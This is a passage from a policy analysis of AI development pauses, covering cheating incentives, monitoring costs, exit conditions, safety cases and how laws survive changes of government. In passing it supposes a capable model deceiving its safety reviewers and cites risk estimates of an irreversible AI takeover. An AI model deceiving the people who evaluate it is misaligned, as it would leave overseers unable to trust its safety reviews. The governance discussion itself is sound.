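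Gan's full model also includes growing compute and AI that speeds up research, with its parameters set so that the follower still needs 12 months to catch up. A leader could therefore pause alone for up to a year before the follower overtook it. If the leader guarded its ideas well enough to halve the rate at which they spread, the follower would need 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip export controls might, would raise that time to only 13.3 months.

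In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States is only a few months ahead of China in AI research but has about nine times as much compute. Parrack also estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one could do research about 1.9 times as fast. The United States could thus slow down, lose some of its lead and still have the compute to speed up again.

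But Parrack also warns that China could erase much or all of the research lead overnight by stealing an American model or the secrets behind it. A government that planned to pause for a year because it was a year ahead might lose that lead in the first week.

### Why the response window shrinks

When both countries agree to pause, the gap between them stays the same, but one could secretly resume. The response window is the time the other has to discover this and restart before it loses its position. In Gan's main example, the follower cheats, and the window ends when it overtakes the paused leader.

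The longer a pause runs, the less time the leader has to react if a follower cheats, because a secret programme can use the compute that has accumulated in the meantime. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it began cheating on the first day, 8.6 months if it began after one year, and 5.7 months if it began after two, even though the leader's apparent lead would not have changed.

Gan gives each country a score for every outcome:

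- 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other country does not respond in time
- 2.5 if both countries keep to the pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other advances.

A country that discovers cheating in time will restart, because racing is worth more to it than waiting. The cheater then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If inspectors have a probability p of catching it in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average. A probability of about 32 per cent is enough to deter a secret programme, because it reduces the value of cheating to 2.5, the same as complying.

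A shorter window requires more monitoring for the same chance of detection. If inspectors find secret programmes at an average rate of m a month, their chance of finding one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To keep this chance at 32 per cent, m × w has to stay at 0.383. If the window halves, m has to double, which costs twice as much in Gan's model.

Each country gains 1.5 points from the pause (2.5 minus 1.0), and neither will accept monitoring that takes away more than that. Enough monitoring to deter cheating takes 0.86 points from each country at the start, 1.20 after a year and 1.80 after two years. The loss reaches 1.5 points at month 18.9, when the response window is down to 6.9 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would lose more from monitoring than it gains from the pause.

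| Assumptions | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never worthwhile |

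Matched safety research makes the pause more valuable. In the main example, countries that keep to the pause still face a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. Gan's simulation suggests that matched research would cut this to 6.8 per cent. The score for mutual cooperation then rises to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and each country will pay more for monitoring.

### How much do the dates depend on Gan's assumptions?

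Gan chose the scores and the cost of monitoring to illustrate the argument, and took the follower's lag and catch-up time from AI Futures Project estimates. None of the dates is a forecast. If the leader would win 55 per cent of the control instead of 50 in an open race, the follower has less to gain from the pause, and the date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

The leader could also cheat, and the main example assumes that its secret programme would always take 12 months to become decisive. If growing compute shortened that time as well, cooperation would last only until month 12.4.

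Gan also models being overtaken as decisive, even if it is temporary. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day of a three-year pause and passes the waiting leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first, less than four months after it restarts. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

Even in the main example, deterrence gives limited protection. A 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter governments that weigh gains and losses as Gan assumes. But a government that misjudged the odds or cared more about winning might start a secret programme anyway, and inspectors would then have a 68 per cent chance of failing to catch it in time.

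The scores also assume that racing is less dangerous than it is in Gan's own simulations, where a full-speed race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than race a cheater, so its threat to restart would not be credible at first. Six months of safety research would make the threat credible, and cooperation would be worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

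As long as compute keeps growing and nothing else changes, a secret programme that starts later will catch up faster. The dates are less certain than the direction of this effect.

### What this means for a pause with a date and one without

A pause with an end date can finish before monitoring becomes too expensive. The end date also makes late cheating less useful, because a country that began cheating with three months left would not have time to overtake its rival before the rival lawfully restarted. On Gan's main assumptions, a pause of about 25 months might therefore hold to the end. By month 18.9, the follower would need almost seven months to catch up, and only about six would remain. This is optimistic, because a late cheater could still get a head start on the restart, which Gan's scores do not include.

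A three-year pause would be harder to sustain. From month 19 to about month 32, the follower would have time to overtake the leader, and the monitoring needed to deter the follower would cost more than the pause was worth.

A halt with no end date has no protected final months, and if compute keeps growing, the response window keeps shrinking towards zero. The halt would remain legally in force, but each government would have more reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating. Supporters find an undated halt attractive because it continues by default, but it still depends on countries wanting to obey it.

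Limits on chips could solve much of the problem. If neither country's compute grew, a secret programme would have no more of it in year ten than in year one, and the window would stay the same length. Scher and colleagues' chip restrictions therefore suit a treaty of unlimited duration. The five-year pause in Plan A would run past every date in the table, so it would also need tight limits on chips, or much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes.

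### Preparing for the last day

Finke's warning that developers would prepare for the end of a limit applies most clearly when they know the date. A company could order chips for delivery in the final months, build data centres, collect training data and test ideas on models small enough to be legal. As soon as the pause expired, it could begin a larger training run than anyone had attempted before. Its competitors would probably do the same for fear of falling behind.

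Stockpiling chips costs more when nobody knows how long the wait will be. Suppose keeping an idle cluster costs $1 billion a year, and having it ready on the day the restrictions end is worth $2 billion. A company that knew the date could take delivery three months early and pay $250 million. Under a halt with a 20 per cent chance of ending each year, it would wait five years on average and pay $5 billion, so it would do better not to stockpile.

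That difference shrinks if the company can use the chips in the meantime. It can earn revenue for years by running existing models for customers, then switch the chips to training when the law allows. Storing ideas costs even less, because researchers can write down promising methods and wait. Governments would find it much harder to detect this than to count chips.

Companies could also prepare for the end of a condition-based halt once they could see it coming. If four of the five evaluators needed for certification were satisfied and the fifth was wavering, companies would order more chips, much as they would before a set end date. A large order would be riskier, though, because the fifth evaluator might never agree.

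Preparing for the restart also makes a dated pause harder to renew. A company that had spent billions on chips would lobby harder against an extension than one that had spent nothing. Governments could make stockpiling less rewarding by raising the training limit in small steps after the pause, so that a company with a huge cluster could not use all of it at once.

### Leicht's objection

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) suggests it would be a blunder to halt AI progress and resume it later in a worse position. Leicht's earlier *Press Play To Continue* (2026) makes the argument more fully and describes present conditions as unusually favourable. Developers already use almost all the compute they can get, so scarce hardware limits sudden jumps in capability. Several private companies lead the field, and democracies control most of the supply chain for advanced AI.

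A pause could undo these advantages. Investors who lost money might not come back, and if only the United States paused, Leicht expects compute, capital and talent to move abroad, beyond the reach of American law. A treaty might prevent this, but AI development could still move to any country that refused to join. Leicht also thinks Congress would probably pass a domestic pause first and leave the much harder treaty for later.

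Supporters of a pause reply that Leicht treats it as merely reshuffling present conditions, when its purpose is to use the time to make AI safer. The present arrangement is also less valuable to people who expect it to end in disaster, because the country AI companies are in matters less if they are likely to build a superintelligence that nobody can control. Leicht does not think the current path leads to that outcome, and this disagreement accounts for much of the dispute.

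Leicht's objection is stronger against a long national halt than against a short one. Companies would need years to rebuild the chip supply chain elsewhere, and few would begin because of a six-month pause. An undated halt would give them a reason to start at once. A short pause would do less damage to the industry's present structure, but companies could also wait it out more easily because they would keep their teams and chips ready.

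Leicht prefers pacing because governments could keep adjusting the speed of AI development as they learned how well institutions were coping. That would avoid a sudden restart, although Leicht admits that nobody has yet worked out how to pace development well.

### How fast will safety research go?

The speed of safety research is probably the hardest thing to predict. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. If both countries paused for two years, the overall risk of catastrophe would fall from 80 per cent to 7 per cent. But this result depends on the danger ending once the first country reaches the final milestone, for example because it can then protect everyone. If the other country's AI remains dangerous until that country also reaches the milestone, the risk after the same two-year pause is 79 per cent.

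Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long people now alive should want to wait. Like Carlsmith, Bostrom weighs safer AI against the deaths that occur during the delay. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 with it, if it worked as intended. In the simplest version, the best delay in years is

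t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the initial risk that superintelligence kills everyone and r is the rate at which research lowers that risk. The yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence (0.025) and m₁ after it (about 0.0007). If the formula gives a negative number, it is best not to wait at all.

With an initial risk of 20 per cent, the formula gives no delay if research removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year, because more people would die waiting than the research would save. If research removes 10 per cent a year, the best delay is eight months, and at 30 per cent a year it is 3.2 years. At 90 per cent a year it falls to 1.3 years, because research soon removes most of the risk. With an initial risk of 50 per cent and research that removes 10 per cent a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. Nobody knows the initial risk or the rate at which research would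 reduce it well enough to choose between these answers.

Bostrom leaves future generations out of his analysis, and counting them would justify a much longer delay. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of general human-level work, because researchers could then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years, a plan he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan works only if companies can stop at that point. Lifland would pause earlier, partly because an early pause would show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

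In another version of Bostrom's model, developers run safety tests during the delay. The best plan is then to go ahead early if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing, which a fixed delay doesn't allow. In theory, this favours a condition-based halt. But the tests in the model can rarely distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, and they help only if the people in charge act on the results.

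Bostrom also thinks a temporary pause could go on indefinitely, because decision-makers might postpone the launch each time its date arrived. Competition would probably prevent this if several rivals were free to go ahead. Bostrom worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad control over timing. An end date would not help if that body could keep moving it.

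## Can the conditions for resuming AI development be written down and judged?

Lawmakers can easily write down a condition for resuming AI development, but it is hard to check whether a condition that bears directly on safety has been met. Meeting a condition that is easier to check is only weak evidence that AI has become safe. Someone must also have the authority to declare the condition met, and anyone who can block that declaration can prolong the halt.

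### Who could declare a condition met?

Most of the proposed conditions fall into five kinds.

| Condition | Who could declare it met | Who could block that |
|---|---|---|
| Expert consensus | A council of scientists | A few dissenters, if the rule requires near-unanimity, or governments that control appointments |
| Public consent | Voters in a referendum, or their legislature | Whoever decides whether to hold the vote |
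| A technical result | Independent testers | Officials who set the pass mark |
| An institution in place | The governments that create it | Any government whose membership is required, or a legislature that refuses to fund it |
| Absence of incidents | Whoever keeps the official count | Anyone who deliberately causes an incident |

A council's answer would depend on what governments asked it. Finke suggests they could ask how likely a catastrophe such as human extinction is over the next 25 years, with and without the limits. The experts would then make the whole decision. A government that worried more about unemployment than about rogue AI, or that would accept more risk than the experts, might refuse to join. Governments could instead give the council a list of research problems and ask only whether anyone had solved them. That would leave the experts less room to disagree, but someone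 would have to choose problems whose solution would make AI safe. Finke expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts today would produce many contradictory answers about the risks and how to address them.

Public consent shows whether people accept a risk but doesn't measure how large the risk is. A referendum gives a clear result, while an opinion poll's result can depend on the wording of the question. For a worldwide halt, the drafters would also have to decide whose consent counted, and some governments would in practice answer for their citizens.

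Even a technical exit condition, which sounds more objective, can be met by a system whose safeguards people later break. Finke describes a test of one AI system's safeguards in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make it produce harmful content. None of them succeeded on all ten test cases, so the system would have met an exit condition based on that test. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

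Other technical conditions would require a deeper understanding of AI models. Researchers might have to prove mathematically that a model obeys its safety requirements, which Finke says many developers treat as out of reach. Or they might have to explain a model's outputs completely by identifying every concept it uses to produce them. Many researchers are working towards this but have not agreed on how to tell when they have succeeded.

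It is much easier to check whether an institution exists. Scher and colleagues, for example, included a single international AI project among their suggested conditions. Such a project could reduce the pressure to race, but its managers would still have to decide when it was safe to build more capable models. If the condition required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the halt in force by staying out.

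Counting incidents is also fairly simple, though people may dispute whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. One database that Finke cites recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an incident on purpose. A year with few incidents would also be weak evidence that resuming is safe, because it would show only that existing models had done little harm, not that more powerful ones would.

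### Finke's grades for seven exit rules

Finke grades seven kinds of exit rule on four criteria:

- accuracy, or how well the rule tracks whether people have dealt with the risks, even when someone tries to manipulate it
- verifiability, or how clearly everyone can tell that the rule has been satisfied
- sovereignty, or how free each government remains to leave if it changes its mind
- precedent, or how well similar rules have worked in earlier agreements.

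| Exit rule | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit rule | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
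| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Preparedness includes safety research and society's ability to cope with effects such as cyberattacks and job losses. Finke puts both expert consensus and technical results under this heading. Public consent has no row of its own. Finke does not grade the last rule on accuracy or verifiability, because both depend on what the parties eventually write.

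A fixed time limit and progress in preparedness have opposite strengths. Everyone can tell when a time limit has expired, and many treaties have used one, but it expires whether or not AI has become safer. Progress in preparedness is the only rule that Finke rates highly for accuracy, but it has little precedent.

These grades are one author's judgements, and some are debatable. Finke's table rates the precedent for having no exit rule as medium, but the accompanying text calls it low. The preparedness grade also covers conditions as different as whether a council has voted, which anyone can check, and whether researchers have fully explained a model, which even specialists might disagree about.

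The best rule also depends on how much each criterion matters. Finke does not add up the grades, but suppose a high grade is worth 3 points, a medium one 2 and a low one 1. If all four criteria count equally, the fixed time limit comes first with 9 points, and preparedness gets 8. But if governments fear AI as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, Finke expects them to care most about accuracy, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. With those criteria weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1, preparedness comes first with 23 points, and the time limit gets 19. Less worried governments would give accuracy less weight, which would favour the time limit.

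### Capability is easier to measure than safety

Many proposals combine a limit on capability with a condition about safety. Amodei, as Lifland quotes him, would block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Companies already make voluntary commitments of this kind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the policies it studied set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons, and called for stronger safeguards for models that approached them.

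*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposes perplexity as a common measure of capability. Perplexity and its equivalent, loss, measure how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains how companies could use it. Each company would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

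Such a limit would adjust to the speed of progress, which a date cannot do. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If companies had to stop once it had fallen by another 0.1, they would reach the limit in about four and a half years at the old rate, but in less than eight months at the new one. Someone who set a date using the old trend would have expected only a seventh of the progress that the new rate would produce by then.

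Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warns that a limit based on loss also has drawbacks. Loss measures only the first stage of training. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A company could therefore use reinforcement learning to make its models more capable without crossing the limit.

Researchers have no comparably simple measure of how well they understand and monitor a model. Even if a law stated the capability limit precisely, people could still disagree about whether a company had done enough to be allowed past it.

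Inspectors would also have to enforce the halt until the condition was met. Lifland (2026) writes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even rules only about safeguards usually require auditors to account for all of a company's compute, because the company could otherwise do forbidden work on hidden chips. Lifland adds that if a halt covered only training runs, unused research improvements would build up much like a compute overhang.

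### The case for safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the usual process, as described in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a developer writes one before a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and a regulator or the company's board uses it to decide. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and other industries later adopted it. Developers are supposed to keep the document up to date from the start of a system's development until it goes out of service.

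A safety case is useful as an exit condition because it applies to a particular system. Reviewers could approve one larger model under stated precautions and refuse another, without having to decide whether AI in general had become safe.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said its best guess at the ideal way to regulate frontier AI was a limit on assessed risk. Several outside organisations would get the same access as a company's employees and estimate the risk from the company's work over a set period. The government would average their estimates and could require each company to keep the existential risk from its work below, for example, 1 per cent a month. A company over the limit would have to change its methods or slow down.

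The AI Futures Project prefers a risk limit, if done well, to a constant cap on research compute, because most of the delay from a cap comes while models are still relatively weak. A risk limit would slow companies most when the danger was greatest. It would also reward them for choosing safer methods, such as keeping a model's reasoning readable to humans, and let them advance when they had strong evidence of safety.

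Someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. In the group's example, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the risk limit might reduce this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1 per cent risk every month, the combined risk would reach 40 per cent in 17 months. A company could meet the 1 per cent limit with a safety case that American aviation regulators would reject, since they allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

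Who should judge whether the conditions have been met is just as contentious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing down. Amodei does want outside evaluators to work inside each company and check its safety practices. But even independent evaluators may not know what to look for. Scher and colleagues write that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values.

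*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving much of the judging to AI. An outside or government agency would build several forecasting models that could read every frontier company's code and research notes. Each model would independently estimate the chance of events such as a biological disaster over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. Regulators would then have numbers to compare and act on, but all the forecasters would be built on frontier models and might share blind spots.

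### Westover's objections

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a critique of safety cases by one of its writers (Westover, 2026). The paper considers a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. If the auditors are not convinced, the company must halt development until it answers their concerns.

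Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to make unprincipled judgements about complicated and disputed arguments, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects them to approve dangerous models, and companies to carry on much as before "but now with a stamp of approval".

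The other main objection is that auditors would examine only part of the danger. Spies could steal a company's methods even if the company never deployed a dangerous model. Waiting for a model to fail could also mean stopping too late, which Westover compares to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. A promise to stop later is harder to believe than a slowdown now.

Westover adds that regulators could hold development back for too long or, with no clear standard to apply, favour some companies over others. The system might also discourage companies from running tests in which their models could misbehave. A rule that required a period without incidents before development resumed could have the same effect, since a company that did not look for problems would report fewer of them.

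The argument about braking late applies much less to a halt already in force, because the safety case then determines only whether companies may resume. The argument about weak evidence still applies in full. Auditors who would approve a dangerous model under pressure before a halt might do the same to end one, and a long halt would probably increase the pressure.

Westover recommends immediate limits that need no judgement of safety, such as a six-month waiting period for new models, while researchers develop a science of risk assessment. The article also favours seeking an international ban until people know how to build powerful AI safely. That would be a condition-based halt, so Westover does not reject conditions altogether. The test for ending the ban would have to come from the new science.

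Lifland accepts that, for now, the government cannot avoid contested judgements when it blocks a model. He would still give it that power, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, doubts that companies will keep promises that depend on ambiguous evidence, and would rather see a company pause first and resume if its rivals do not follow. Outsiders could judge that condition more easily than a safety case, but it does not depend on whether AI has become safe.

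### What a pass would mean if the test makes mistakes

An unreliable test of readiness can still be better than a fixed end date. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that safety researchers are ready for development to resume, and that they pass a review 90 per cent of the time if they are ready and 20 per cent of the time if they are not.

Out of 100 such cases, researchers are ready in 20 and pass in 18 of those. They are not ready in the other 80 but still pass in 16 of them. So 18 of the 34 passes are correct, and researchers who pass have a 53 per cent chance of being ready. If development resumed on a set date instead, the chance would be 20 per cent.

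But under a halt with no end date, reviewers may repeat the test until someone passes. If researchers remain unready through five independent reviews, they have a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing at least once. The table compares four rules, assuming that nobody's readiness changes between reviews.

| Rule for resuming | Ready cases that resume, out of 20 | Unready cases that resume, out of 80 | Chance of being ready if development resumes |
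|---|---|---|---|
| A date alone | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| One review | 18 | 16 | 53% |
| Any pass in five reviews | 20 | 54 | 27% |
| Two passes in a row within five reviews | 20 | 11 | 65% |

A law that lets companies apply as often as they like and accepts a single pass would therefore lose much of the benefit of testing. Requiring two passes in a row would prevent most mistaken approvals and rarely delay a field that is ready past the fifth review. In practice, researchers might become ready between reviews, so a later pass could be more believable than these figures suggest.

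The benefit of a second pass also depends on the reviews being independent. It would add little if the same panel used the same flawed test each time, because the panel could repeat its mistake. Companies could also learn to pass without becoming safer. If unready researchers passed half the time, there would be only a 31 per cent chance that researchers who passed once were ready.

Legislators could use the same test under a fixed-duration pause by holding a review shortly before the end date. If the review failed, the pause would still end unless they had the votes to renew it, whereas a condition-based halt would stay in place. Legislators could also set a later end date without a review, but this would match a single review only if the chance of readiness had reached 53 per cent by then.

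Even a 53 per cent chance of being ready would be far too low for anyone who expects a mistake to be fatal. For a single test to raise that chance to 95 per cent, it could wrongly pass unready researchers only about 1.2 per cent of the time. Nobody knows how often a real test would make this error. Researchers could estimate this by hiding known flaws in weaker models and counting how often reviewers missed them, but reviewers might miss more flaws in a more capable model that was trying to deceive them.

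## Which design better survives a change of government?

A halt whose conditions take years to meet will probably outlast the government that imposed it, and so will a pause of more than a year or two. The next government may not want the measure, and it can repeal the measure, let it lapse, or keep it in law but stop enforcing it.

| What the new government does | Pause with an end date | Halt that waits for conditions |
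|---|---|---|
| Repeals it | Possible, but opponents can wait for the date instead | The main legal way out before the condition is met |
| Lets it lapse | Happens on the end date unless a majority renews it | Cannot happen |
| Stops enforcing it | Matters only until the end date | Can continue for as long as that government holds office |

A condition-based halt also depends on the people who judge the condition, and a new government can often replace them. If the president appointed the seven evaluators in the earlier example, five new appointees could lift the halt without a vote in Congress.

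An American president can undo much of a law by refusing to enforce it. In April 2024 President Biden signed a law that would ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it by 19 January 2025. Both chambers of Congress had passed the law by large majorities, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously. On 20 January, his first day back in office, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it. He kept extending that order until the owner completed a deal for the American business a year later.

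An unenforced law can still make companies nervous. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until February 2025, when the attorney general assured them in writing that they would face no penalties. Federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, so a company that trained a banned model under a friendly president could face trial under the next one. That risk might not deter a company that expected to build superintelligence within two years.

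### How long laws last when control changes hands

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell published the best-known study of this question in 2010, following 2,059 federal programmes created between 1971 and 2003. Each year Congress altered or ended 4 to 5 per cent of the programmes that were less than ten years old, and ended about 1 per cent, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. The rate rose when control of Congress switched parties. A new Congress was more likely to cut or end a programme if its views were far from those of the Congress that created the programme.

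If an AI halt lasted as well as these federal programmes, it would have a 95 per cent chance of surviving five years and a 79 per cent chance of surviving that long unchanged. It would probably do worse, because federal programmes pay people who then defend them, and a halt would pay almost nobody. This support is partly why programmes become harder to change after about ten years.

Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead studied outright repeals of major laws between 1877 and 2012. Repeal was most likely when an ideologically united majority had returned to power after a long time in the minority, according to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* For a majority like the Republicans who took over Congress in 1995 after 40 years in the House minority, one standard deviation more unity roughly tripled the chance of repeal, raising it by 208 per cent. For a party that had controlled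 both chambers throughout the previous decade, more unity made no difference.

Few recent majorities have waited that long. The Democrats who take over Congress in January 2027 last controlled the Senate two years earlier and the House four years earlier. Even if the risk tripled, a 1 per cent yearly chance of repeal would become only 3 per cent. But Ragusa and Birkhead also found that Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war ended. A halt that Congress adopted in alarm after an AI disaster could be at similar risk once the alarm faded.

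Even a majority that opposes a law can seldom repeal it alone. Frances Lee and James Curry examined 254 policy priorities of congressional majority parties over 30 years. Only 10, or 4 per cent, were clear successes without support from the minority party's members and top leaders, according to Maryland Today's *Majority Party Rules*. The need for minority support protects an open-ended halt from repeal but makes a pause with an end date harder to renew.

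Amendment is a more common danger than repeal. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) showed that Congress was more likely to amend major laws written by diverse coalitions than those written by strong, unified ones. Any federal pause that became law in 2027 or 2028 would have passed a Democratic Congress, almost certainly with a Republican president's signature. By this measure, it would be more likely to be amended than a law written by one united party, although support from both parties might make repeal less likely.

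A law can also survive while losing much of its content. Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, but Congress and the courts removed or weakened several of its most important provisions (Scheffler 2024). Some never took effect, including a tax on expensive employer health plans that Congress postponed twice and repealed in 2019 before anyone had paid it. Scheffler blames this partly on trade-offs between getting the law passed and making it last. An end date on an AI pause is a trade-off of this kind, and so is a delay before the strictest limits begin, which gives opponents time to remove them.

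### Statute, order, treaty or promise

The legal form of a pause can matter more than its duration. A halt "until conditions are met" may last only until the next inauguration if a president imposed it alone.

| Legal form in the United States | Who can end it early | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers | Usually months, if the votes exist |
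| Executive order | The president | A day |
| Treaty or other international agreement | In practice, the president | The notice period, often 6 to 12 months |
| Voluntary pledge | The company that made it | A day |

In October 2023 Biden ordered companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The order had no end date, and Trump revoked it within hours of taking office in January 2025.

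New presidents usually revoke only a few of their predecessors' executive orders. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's in his first year, Barack Obama revoked 9 of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's, according to *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on how long such orders last. But a new president would be very unlikely to overlook an order that stopped frontier AI development. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) wrote that scholars had largely ignored how easily later administrations can change these orders.

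*Persistent Unilateral Action* argues that an order can sometimes change policy permanently by strengthening a group that was too weak to win in Congress, because that group may later be able to defend the policy. An order that required outside evaluators at every AI company might create such a group, since the evaluators would gain expertise, jobs and access they would not want to lose. An order that only banned training would give fewer people a reason to defend it.

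A voluntary pledge does not depend on who governs, but the company that made it can drop it at any time. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call to slow down (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). Shortly before, Anthropic had decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the British government's AI Security Institute for testing.

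### A moratorium that vanished for five weeks

The British government halted fracking in England on 2 November 2019. Fracking releases gas from rock by pumping in fluid at high pressure, and in August it had caused a magnitude 2.9 earthquake at a site in Lancashire. The halt had no end date and was to last until there was compelling new evidence that fracking was safe. But ministers had imposed it by refusing to approve new operations, without an act of Parliament.

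Liz Truss became prime minister in September 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up gas prices. On 22 September, her government lifted the fracking moratorium and published a review by the British Geological Survey, which found that earthquakes caused by fracking were still difficult to predict. Ministers argued that the country should accept more risk to get more gas, and did not claim that the evidence had met the condition for lifting the moratorium.

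Many MPs in Truss's party opposed fracking, and a chaotic parliamentary vote about it on 19 October contributed to her resignation the next day. Her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium within days of taking office, about five weeks after she had lifted it. The Conservatives governed throughout, so a change of leader within the same party was enough to end the halt or bring it back.

No company fracked a well in those five weeks, since each would have needed approvals and time to prepare. A gap of that length would be much more dangerous for an AI halt, because a company with chips and data ready could start a training run on the first day, and the next government could not erase what people had learned from it.

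A statute would have made Truss win a vote in Parliament first. Given the opposition in her party, she might have lost it.

### In and out of the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement on climate change has no end date, yet the United States has joined it twice and left it twice. Obama joined in 2016 without asking for the Senate's consent. Trump announced in June 2017 that the country would leave. Under the agreement, no party could give notice in the first three years, and leaving took another year after notice. The departure took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost.

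Biden began rejoining the Paris Agreement on his first day in office, and the United States was a member again 30 days later. Trump gave notice of withdrawal again in January 2025, and the country left a year after that.

The Paris Agreement's exit rules delayed the first American departure by more than three years, but they did not make Trump's government carry out the agreement. The government stopped working towards the American emissions target as soon as he announced the withdrawal. An AI treaty with a long notice period could have the same weakness, unless inspectors or other countries could stop forbidden training while the departing country was still legally bound.

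A president who withdraws from an agreement can also make it harder for a successor to rejoin. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States out of the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so his successor may need to do more than sign a letter to rejoin the agreement.

Congress can try to stop presidents from withdrawing from treaties on their own. In 2023 it passed a law that forbids a president to withdraw from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It could protect an AI treaty in the same way, but the Constitution does not mention withdrawal from treaties, and courts might not uphold the restriction.

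### Who would be in office on the last day?

The length of a pause determines which government has to renew it. Suppose the United States adopts one on 1 July 2027. Each Congress lasts two years, and the table assumes that presidents serve out their terms.

| Length | End date | President | Congress | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1 January 2028 | Trump | 120th, elected in 2026 | Start of a presidential election year |
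| Two years | 1 July 2029 | Winner of the 2028 election | 121st, elected in 2028 | Just over five months after the inauguration |
| Five years | 1 July 2032 | Winner of the 2028 election | 122nd, elected in 2030 | Four months before a presidential election |

When the six-month pause ended, the people who had adopted it would decide whether to renew it. They would have had little time to learn anything new, but they would know why they had acted. If they kept renewing it for six months at a time, the third end date would be 1 January 2029, two days before a new Congress meets and 19 days before a new president takes office. The outgoing government could renew it then to give its successors until July to decide.

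The two-year pause would be the most exposed to a change of government. A new president would have to decide within months whether to renew it, with many senior officials not yet in place. Biden had even less time to extend New START in 2021, but he could do it without Congress. A new president in 2029 would need Congress to pass a renewal, and would probably also be asking it to pass a budget and other early priorities.

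By the end of the five-year pause, voters would have elected a new House twice and filled two-thirds of the Senate's seats. Renewal would come up during a presidential campaign, which could force candidates to take a position or lead them to avoid the vote. A condition-based halt adopted on the same day would have no renewal deadline, but every new president and Congress could try to repeal it.

Plan A would have to survive much longer.

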